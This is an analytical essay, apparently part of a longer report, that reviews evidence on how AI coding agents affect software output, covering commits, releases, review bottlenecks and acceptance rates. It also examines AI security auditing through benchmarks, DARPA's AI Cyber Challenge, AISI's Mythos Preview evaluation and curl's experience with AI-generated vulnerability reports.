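Suppose projects that start using an agent go from 40 merged changes a month to 60, while similar projects without one go from 38 to 48. The adopters gained 20 and the others gained 10, so the estimated effect is 10 changes a month. The adopters would have reached 50 if they had gained only 10 like the others, so the estimated increase is 20%.

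This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers usually check that the groups were changing at similar rates beforehand, but that check can't detect other changes that happen at the time of adoption. If a start-up raises money, then hires five engineers and buys an AI tool in the same month, the calculation counts the new engineers' work as an effect of the tool.

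### Two studies of Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. Many of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 29% (95% interval roughly 4% to 58%), and the number of commits didn't change significantly. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by 30%, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

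Most of the extra warnings appeared because the projects had more code. After adjusting for project size, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though the code was still about 9% more complex than expected.

They argue that the added complexity later slowed the projects down. But they estimate that complexity would have had to rise several times over to cancel out Cursor's benefit, so they suggest that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using it. The projects still produced more code in months when someone was editing the Cursor settings, but this is weaker evidence for that suggestion than it seems, because people are more likely to edit settings when they are busy with the project anyway.

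The settings file doesn't show how many contributors used Cursor or which model they chose. Developers in both groups could have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with normal practice at the time, not with working without AI.

Sarkar's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, also from 2025, found a larger gain in organisations that used Cursor. Their weekly merges rose by 39% after Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. Sarkar had data on 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, but the 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that didn't. With a comparison group that small, one company's bad quarter could noticeably change the result.

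LeadDev reports that organisations in Sarkar's study didn't undo significantly more of their merged changes in the short term, and that bug fixes became a smaller share of their work. These figures wouldn't include faults that take a year to surface. The difference from the open-source result may come partly from the setting, since volunteers can drop a tool that annoys them, while employees may have managers who want the licence used.

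### From commits to releases

Later studies cover newer agents and follow the work closer to release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had agents.

Developers who began using agents such as Claude Code alongside their own work wrote 741% more lines of code. But they made only 109% more commits, opened 65% more pull requests and published 20% more releases. With all the AI tools combined, from autocomplete to unattended agents, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. According to MIT Sloan, the unattended agents have no separate figure for releases because they can't publish software themselves.

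These figures are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as a 200% increase. Among the most active quarter of developers, who averaged about 20 commits a week, agents increased commits by 62%. That figure is probably a better guide to what a company would see.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription with no AI features. Their activity jumped, then returned to normal within weeks. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, kept a 23% increase. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the gain seen after adopting AI, but not most of it.

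One part of the study by Demirer and colleagues addresses whether better models lead to more work. They followed developers who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study. The rise after Opus 4.5 matches many programmers' reports of a leap at the end of 2025, and its timing is hard to explain by practice alone. But the data cover only about four weeks of Opus 4.5, Claude Code's own software was also changing, and the rise is in commits, not releases.

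Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new applications across four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but people didn't use new applications more in their first three months. Some of the benefit may be delayed, because code written today may not ship for weeks or months (Quartz, 2026). National statistics are too coarse to settle the question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1% above a year earlier, but that figure covers nearly every kind of business and every cause of growth.

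Public projects also leave out the private code that many professionals are paid to write. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 companies, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. After companies adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Older AI assistants, which mainly suggest code, had raised these measures by only 5% to 12%.

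The number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly after companies adopted agents, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. A task counted as finished only once its code was in use. To check whether teams had begun taking on bigger tasks, they also predicted how long each one would take an engineer, and found no change.

These results are still consistent with a 10% gain, which most companies would welcome. The estimates average over everyone at a company that adopted agents, including people who never used one, so they better reflect what a company gains from buying the tool than what a keen user gains from it.

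### Review as a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton trace much of the shortfall to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The software vendor Faros AI reported a similar pattern in July 2025, based on data from more than 10,000 developers. According to *New research shows AI-assisted coding isn't moving delivery* (2025), developers who used AI merged 98% more pull requests, and those pull requests were 154% bigger, which together imply about five times as much changed code. Review times rose by 91%, yet developers finished only 21% more tasks, and the time from starting a change to delivering it didn't improve. These are correlations from a company that sells measurement tools, but the much more careful study by Chen and Stratton found similar results.

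Even without delays in review, faster coding has a limited effect because coding is only part of the job. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code makes up 25% to 35% of software development. If coding takes a share *c* of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, total output rises by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/s}-1$$

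If coding takes up 30% of working time (*c* = 30%), doubling its speed raises output by 18%. If a newer model doubles the speed again, output rises by another 10%. Even if coding took no time, the total gain would be 43%.

That calculation assumes that people spend the time they save on the rest of the job. Demirer and colleagues' model is less forgiving, because it holds the amount of human effort at the next stage fixed. They estimate how well extra code can make up for a shortage of that effort, on a scale where zero means not at all, and get 0.25. At that value, multiplying the amount of code by *A* multiplies output at the next stage by

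$$\left(\theta A^{-3} + 1-\theta\right)^{-1/3}$$

where θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when there is 1% more code. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and no amount of code could raise it noticeably further. In practice a team could move people from writing to reviewing or let AI do some of the reviewing, so the limit isn't permanent.

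Deciding what to build can hold up work in the same way. If a company can't agree on whether its invoices should show prices with or without tax, an agent that writes both versions in ten minutes doesn't help it decide.

This evidence supports the view that something is keeping teams from benefiting from abilities the models already have. But reviewers also sent back more of the code, so some of the delay comes from the code itself, and better models could reduce that part.

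### Delivery speed and stability

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people in the industry about how quickly their teams deliver software and how often it breaks. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses. Greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, the reverse of the previous year's result, but also with less stable software.

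The DORA report says that AI "improves" delivery and "increases" instability, but a survey can't show that AI caused either change. A passage quoted by RedMonk (2025) more precisely says that of two people with similar traits and workplaces, the one who uses AI more will *report* more instability. Teams with good automated tests may adopt AI sooner and also deliver faster because of those tests. Survey answers may also be inaccurate, since METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their own speed.

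DORA followed this in 2026 with a report on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that in DORA's model the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. A team that also makes 20% more changes would have 44% more failures. The post also gives a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Those two figures can't describe the same average team unless its pull requests fell by more than half, so neither is a safe basis for estimating the cost of AI.

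### How often projects accept agents' changes

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents submitted on GitHub. Projects merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and the rest were still open. The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot.

These acceptance rates depend on more than the quality of the agents' work. The median decision on Codex's changes took less than an hour, compared with 13 hours for Copilot's. When a decision is that quick, the person who asked for the change may often have approved it too. Acceptance also varies with the kind of work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher acceptance for documentation changes, where the rate reached 92% for Codex.

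Acceptance also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the agents' attempts to make software faster, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Some of these projects may have received better code, but others probably just had a policy for or against agents.

Comparisons within the same projects are fairer, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two. In one, popular projects accepted agents' changes less often than people's. In the other, developers' Claude Code pull requests were merged less often than those they wrote themselves, though He and colleagues report that 83.8% of the 567 Claude Code pull requests were still merged.

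Projects sometimes reject changes without finding a fault in them. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that the most common pattern among unmerged changes was abandonment, meaning that a project closed the change after it had received little or no human attention. A better model wouldn't necessarily reduce abandonment, and might increase it by producing more changes to read. Most of these acceptance figures appeared by February 2026, so they provide little evidence about Opus 4.5 and its successors.

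### AI companies' accounts of their own engineering

Any large gain should appear first at AI companies, because they get the newest models first and their employees know how to use them. But these companies also sell the tools, so they have an incentive to report gains. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. This figure measures AI use rather than productivity. If Google's engineers wrote as much code by hand as before and AI added three times that amount, AI's share would be 75% whether or not the extra code was useful.

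Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% could include both changes that a person steered with one sentence and changes that a person half rewrote.

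The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also connects it with the faster release schedule. Both accounts could be true if AI's help is making up for progress that is getting harder by other means. Although the October account included figures, Google has something to gain from either one, because customers and investors like to hear that its AI speeds up research, while governments worried about self-improving AI would rather hear that it doesn't.

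OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks also show well short of full automation. Even when an agent completes a task without help, it may not save time, because the researcher may still spend an hour checking the result.

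## Security auditing tested on known flaws

Checking an agent's output takes up an even larger part of security auditing, the work that led to ZeroPath's March 2025 complaint. An auditor searches a program's code for flaws an attacker could use. To test how well AI does this, researchers often start with code whose flaws they already know, because otherwise they couldn't count the ones a model missed.

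### What an audit demands

An auditor first has to find the relevant code. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects. The median project had about 613,000 lines of code in 1,811 files, and the median fix changed seven lines in one file.

The auditor also has to work out what the program should protect, which the code may never state. In an online shop, for example, customers should see only their own invoices. Finally, the auditor has to notice that one page out of fifty shows an invoice without checking whose it is. That page looks normal to anyone who hasn't worked out the rule.

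Short security tests leave most of this out. A common kind is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the solver must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The solver knows from the start that there is a way in, and finding the flag confirms success. An auditor may have nothing to find and has to decide when to stop looking. A puzzle solver's wrong guesses waste only the solver's time, but a developer has to investigate an auditor's.

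### The arithmetic of false alarms

Recall and precision describe how useful an auditing tool is. Recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. A report of a flaw that doesn't exist is a false positive, or false alarm.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (named blocks of code), and 20 of them contain a real flaw. A model examines every function, catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly reports 2% of the sound ones. Both rates sound good, but the precision is poor:

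$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\times 20}{0.9\times 20 + 0.02\times 9{,}980} = \frac{18}{18+199.6} \approx 8\%$$

The person who sorts the reports gets about 218, and 11 of every 12 are wrong. Checking them all at half an hour each takes 109 hours, or about six hours per real flaw.

Suppose a new model catches all 20 flaws but raises false alarms at the same rate. It gets a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only the flaws found, but its precision rises only from 8% to 9%, which the person sorting the reports won't notice. Even halving the false alarm rate only raises precision to about 15%. For half of the reports to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%. A company in ZeroPath's position could therefore be using a better model and see no benefit.

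The result changes if the model has to demonstrate each flaw with an input that makes the program misbehave in a way another program can detect. Suppose it does this for 12 of the 18 real flaws it caught and, by accident, for one of the 200 false ones. The reader gets 13 reports, 12 of them real. Recall falls from 90% to 60%, but the reader can read every report in an afternoon. Improvements in the model also become visible. A successor that could demonstrate 17 of the 18 would give the reader five more real flaws for very little extra work.

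Some flaws are hard to detect automatically. A crash is easy to detect, but an online shop that shows a customer the wrong invoice keeps running normally. Someone would have to write down the rule this breaks before a program could check for it.

### Heelan's hundred runs

Early evidence on both kinds of error comes from *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025). (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.) Heelan, a security researcher, had found a flaw by hand in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and tested whether models could find it too. Heelan gave each model the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw, named the type of error to look for, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Each model got the same request 100 times, without a scaffold.

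OpenAI's o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised false alarms in 28. The published counts add up to 102. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. The difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The difference between 8 and 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance, so there was real progress on this flaw between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, which OpenAI released shortly after ZeroPath's complaint.

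When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines instead, o3 found the flaw in only one run out of 100. But another of its reports described a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, which became the CVE in the title. Heelan put the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. He had proposed the obvious fix for the original flaw, and some of o3's reports correctly described that fix as incomplete.

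A low success rate matters less if someone can repeat the request cheaply. With an 8% chance per run, 20 runs have an 81% chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would also produce five or six false alarms, so the benefit depends on how the user checks the reports. Heelan later commented that it wouldn't matter if 99% of the answers were nonsense, as long as there was a way to verify them.

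These success rates are out of date, since o3 is more than a year and a half old. The experiment also left out most of the work of an audit, because Heelan had already chosen the code and knew it contained a flaw.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested complete systems on much more code. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams entered software that had to find and repair flaws. The rules prohibited human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Teams earned points for proving that a flaw existed and for repairing it correctly, and accuracy and speed also affected their scores.

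DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that teams in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, teams found 37% and repaired 25%. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70, so older accounts have lower percentages.

The 86% combines the results of all seven systems. NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that the runner-up alone found 28 flaws and repaired 19. Those are 44% and 30% of the planted flaws. A customer would normally run one system, so the lower figures are a better guide to what a single system could do at the time.

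The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. This is better evidence of practical value, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developers have overlooked for years. But nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained, so recall can't be calculated for them. In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 flaws in more than 30 pieces of software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

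DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful submission as a task, whether it is a proof, a repair or an assessment of someone else's report. Several teams could submit the same flaw. The total cost was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws. That is still a reasonable price, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

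### CyberGym and its successor

The AI Cyber Challenge happened only once, so it can't show how newer models would have done. *CyberGym* (June 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects, allows that comparison. The agent gets the old code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old program but not the repaired one.

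The best agents at first succeeded about 20% of the time on *CyberGym*. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a security-capable model, in April 2026 and released it only to selected organisations. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) warns against comparing the 83% directly with the early scores, because GPT-5's 22%, the previous published best, came from a subset of 300 tasks.

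Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described the benchmark in June as essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. Epoch AI also uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9.

The larger problem is that the agent gets a description of the flaw, so the audit only tests whether it can reproduce what was described. Shi and colleagues removed the description in CyberGym-E2E, the successor published in June 2026. The agent gets only the project, and has to find a flaw, prove it by causing a crash, and repair it without breaking the project's tests. In an easier version, the agent is given the crash and only has to make the repair. The table shows results for both versions, with a limit of 90 minutes and, unless stated otherwise, $10 per task.

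| Model | Tasks | Repair only | Find, prove and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | First 615 | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | First 615 | not reported | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | First 615 | 58.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | First 615 | 77.6% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All 920 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | All 920 | 85.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | All 920 | 87.1% | 65.9% |
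| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All 920 | 83.0% | 43.8% |

Switching from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have nearly doubled the success rate of a company that used Claude for the whole job, but made almost no difference to one that used it only to repair known flaws. The added tasks may be easier than the first 615, which would exaggerate the improvement, but Claude's repair scores hardly changed, so at least the new tasks weren't much easier to repair.

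Earlier models showed the same pattern. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In May 2025, the two agents best at repairs fixed 90% and 87.5% of the flaws when they knew which one to fix.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain the results on CyberGym-E2E. Opus 4.5 did about equally well on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended (19.4% and 18.8%). GPT-5.2 did worse on the newer flaws (13.0% against 21.7%), but the difference could be due to chance.

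A successful attempt may also fix a different flaw from the one the researchers had in mind. GPT-5.4's repair removed the recorded flaw in only 22.2% of tasks, and in its other successful attempts it had found and fixed something else. Both kinds of fix would help a security team, but they wouldn't show that the agent would catch two-thirds of the flaws in the team's code. The score also ignores false alarms and covers only memory errors that cause detectable crashes in C and C++ programs. ZeroPath's customers also worried about flaws that don't cause such crashes.

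A newer test has models look for flaws in web applications without seeing the source code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, gives OpenAI's results. GPT-6 Astra found 32.0% of the flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber, a version with extra security training, found 40.3%. The agent has to probe a running application from outside, so the test measures how well it finds flaws but not how well it reads code.

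### The UK institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview

The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview on attacks rather than audits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. AISI notes that even these puzzles test particular skills in isolation.

It therefore also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished. Three successes in ten would be thin evidence alone, but the model also completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version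 of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts in May 2026.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' security abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but not that it could attack well-defended ones. The results are only indirect evidence about auditing. They show that the model can stay on task through a long security exercise, as an audit of a large project also requires, but they don't measure how many flaws it would miss in half a million lines of code or how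 often it would report flaws that don't exist.

### Small models and isolated code

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview highlighted old flaws the model had found in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight such models tested spotted the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler, and another partly explained it.

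However, the models had not searched for these flaws. Fort, AISLE's founder, had given them the function that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to consider. One reader in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

Another critic asked what the models would report once the flaw was fixed. Fort then gave six models the original and repaired versions of the FreeBSD function, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original and in 12 of 18 on the repaired version. A tool that called everything vulnerable would also have passed the test on the original code. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time, though it failed an easier exercise in which the code looked dangerous but was safe.

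A repaired function is unusually hard to judge because it still resembles the flawed one, so the false alarm rate on ordinary code should be much lower than 12 in 18. Even at a tenth of that rate, the models would raise about 665 false alarms in the program with 10,000 functions and find at most 20 real flaws, so their precision would be at most 3%.

Fort acknowledges these limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would find in a full codebase. Fort argues that a well-designed scaffold picks out suspicious functions anyway, so the models would receive isolated code in practice too. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and a scaffold has no way to select the right hint in advance. Semgrep, another security company, asked models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to look for flaws in the right files without hints, and none found either flaw. AISLE later had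 cheap models find the FreeBSD flaw using a scaffold that narrowed the search, but didn't report doing the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

Some sceptics repeated the original result without mentioning its limits. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport cited it as evidence that Mythos Preview might be little more than a tuned Opus 4.6. Newport also cited a post by the head of the AI company Hugging Face as a separate finding, until a reader pointed out that the post described the same experiment. In the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort has since called the small-model tests "toy experiments" and asked people to judge AISLE by the record of its full system.

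### How much comes from the model

AISLE claims that the advantage lies in the system around the model, while Anthropic gave most of the credit to the model in its announcement. The best way to compare the contributions of the model and the system is to change one and keep the other fixed, as several of the tests did.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then o3 | Heelan's request, no scaffold | Known flaw found in 0, then 8 of 100 runs |
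| Model: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | OpenHands scaffold, 431 projects | 7, then 22 new flaws |
| Scaffold: OpenHands, then Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5, $10 limit | 5.4%, then 10.6% on CyberGym-E2E |
| Model: Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.5 | Claude Code, $10 limit | 10.6%, then 19.2% on CyberGym-E2E |
| Budget: $10, then no cost limit | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 19.2%, then 34.1% on CyberGym-E2E |

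In three successive CyberGym-E2E comparisons, a better scaffold, a better model and a larger budget each nearly doubled the success rate, and together they raised it more than sixfold. OpenHands did worse than Claude Code partly because it read entire files instead of searching for the relevant lines, so it used up its budget sooner.

Much of the gain from the larger budget also depends on the model, though. Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 10.4% to 10.6% when its budget rose from $5 to $10, so more money would probably have helped it little. Opus 4.5 kept improving because it could use the extra time.

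CyberGym compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by giving both models only the current code of each project. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes that led to 7 confirmed new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56 that led to 22. For both models, about two in five crashes led to a new flaw, far better than Heelan's ratio of 1 to 50, which shows how much a demonstration can help. The models couldn't have memorised these flaws, because nobody had reported them. Only four of the flaws were found by both models, so GPT-5 missed three that GPT-4.1 found, and the older model was still useful despite finding far fewer overall.

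The AI Cyber Challenge results suggest that the scaffold matters. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave every finalist the same amount of credit to use their models, yet the runner-up found only about half of the planted flaws that the seven teams found in total. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 bill, and other computing made up the rest. DARPA attributed the results to combining AI with other security techniques.

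By late 2026 the model's share looks larger, at least in exploiting known flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software. Part of the gap comes from GPT-6 Cyber's extra security training, so the gap doesn't measure general progress between the two generations.

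Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview a large advance at exploiting flaws but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding them for the same money, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. Epoch AI attributed the model's lower rate of false positives partly to its skill at building exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it.

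## Security auditing of software in use

In an audit of software already in use, the program's developers decide whether a report matters, and nobody has planted or listed the flaws in advance. Curl, the data transfer program that agents rewrote in Rust in 2026, has one of the most detailed public records of such audits. The same small security team judged the reports throughout, and project lead Stenberg published both the failures and the successes.

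### Invented flaws and useful lists in 2025

In the first half of 2025, about a fifth of the security reports sent to curl were AI "slop", typically long, confident descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. About 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. In his July 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that about two reports arrived each week. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At those rates, the team spent between 30 and 240 working hours for every vulnerability it confirmed.

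Useful reports made with AI began to arrive soon afterwards. In August, Google's Big Sleep team sent the first one that the curl team could confirm. In September a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, the scanner whose maker had complained six months earlier that new models barely improved it. Rogers sent more lists, and so did Fort, the founder of AISLE. By 17 October the curl team had worked through 809 reported issues. Stenberg wrote in a weekly email that the team had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120.

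Stenberg found few complete false positives among the other 85%, but many of the issues were too minor to bother with or were matters of opinion. Because the tools read the source code without having to build curl for a particular system, they could also examine parts of it that older analysers rarely reached. They found a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for over a decade. A malicious server could have triggered it repeatedly until curl used up the computer's memory.

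Good and bad reports continued to arrive together. According to Stenberg, two of the six new reports in one week of December were clearly slop, but AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities the team was preparing to publish. A report's usefulness evidently depended a great deal on who was using the AI and with what software.

### More reports and better ones

curl had paid rewards for security reports since 2019. By July 2025 it had spent more than $90,000 on 81 real flaws. The team ended the payments on 1 February 2026 to discourage junk, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, regretted this and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

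The reports changed at about that time. In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post from 22 April, Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all showed signs of AI use. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024 or slightly higher. The share that described ordinary bugs had risen.

Ending curl's rewards may have helped, but maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had noticed the same trend. curl's decision can't have changed the reports those projects received, so better tools are a more likely explanation.

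The rise in accuracy didn't save the team any time, because the number of reports rose too. At two reports a week with 5% genuine, the team would reject about 1.9 a week and confirm one vulnerability every ten weeks. By late May it was receiving more than one report a day. At seven a week with 15.5% genuine, it would confirm about one vulnerability a week and read about six reports that weren't vulnerabilities, though many of those would still lead to a useful fix.

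These rates also depend on where the team draws the line between a vulnerability and a bug. In April it confirmed a flaw, then Stenberg changed the label to "just a bug". In another case, curl could accept a security certificate that didn't match for website names that begin with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would usually need some access to the victim's computer or network. The team fixed the mistake in December 2025 without calling it a vulnerability.

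The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue, and MITRE sided with the curl team in June. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) justifies being strict by noting that curl has around thirty billion installations and that every new CVE makes work for security staff worldwide.

### The Mythos scan

Anthropic offered some open-source projects access to Mythos Preview. Stenberg accepted but never received access. Instead, someone else with access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report on 6 May 2026.

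The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, and almost none of these were false positives.

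Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the publicity around the model had been "primarily marketing". He also wrote that AI tools find flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser, although some people took the post as a dismissal of AI auditing in general. ZeroPath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg complained that Mythos didn't seem much better than these tools, but acknowledged that they had had easier bugs to find.

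SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that people in the security industry disagreed about what the result meant. Some specialists thought curl was too well tested to have much left to find, while others thought a model as good as Anthropic had described should have found more.

The release of curl 8.21.0 on 24 June settled part of that argument by showing that curl had many vulnerabilities left to find. It fixed 18, a record for a single release, and Mythos had found one of them. Most of the other 17 were probably in the code Mythos scanned, because curl's vulnerabilities had a median age of more than six years. The oldest of the 18 dated from March 2001, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 26 June.

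If all 18 flaws were in the scanned code, the scan found about 6% of them. That is low, but this compares one scan with several weeks of work by many people using many tools. Nobody ran the same scan with an older model, so the result doesn't show whether Mythos was better than its predecessors.

### What the number of CVEs measures

The June record lasted less than four months. The table shows the curl releases from March to October 2026. The figures come from the release notes, except those in the last row, which come from Stenberg's (2026) *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

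| Release | Date | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.19.0 | 11 March | 63 | 4 |
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 49 | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 56 | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 70 | 9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 42 | 22 |

Between the first release and the last, the rate rose from about one vulnerability every 16 days to one every two days. Better models may explain some of this increase, but more people were also searching. AISLE (2026), which found six of the 18 flaws fixed in June, says that Stenberg's post about Mythos set off a wave of research on curl. Some researchers may have taken the phrase "only one vulnerability" as a challenge to find more.

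The September figure is low partly because the team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that it could rest. If the team had rested in September instead, there might have been no October record. The counts therefore reflect the team's working hours as well as the quality of the tools.

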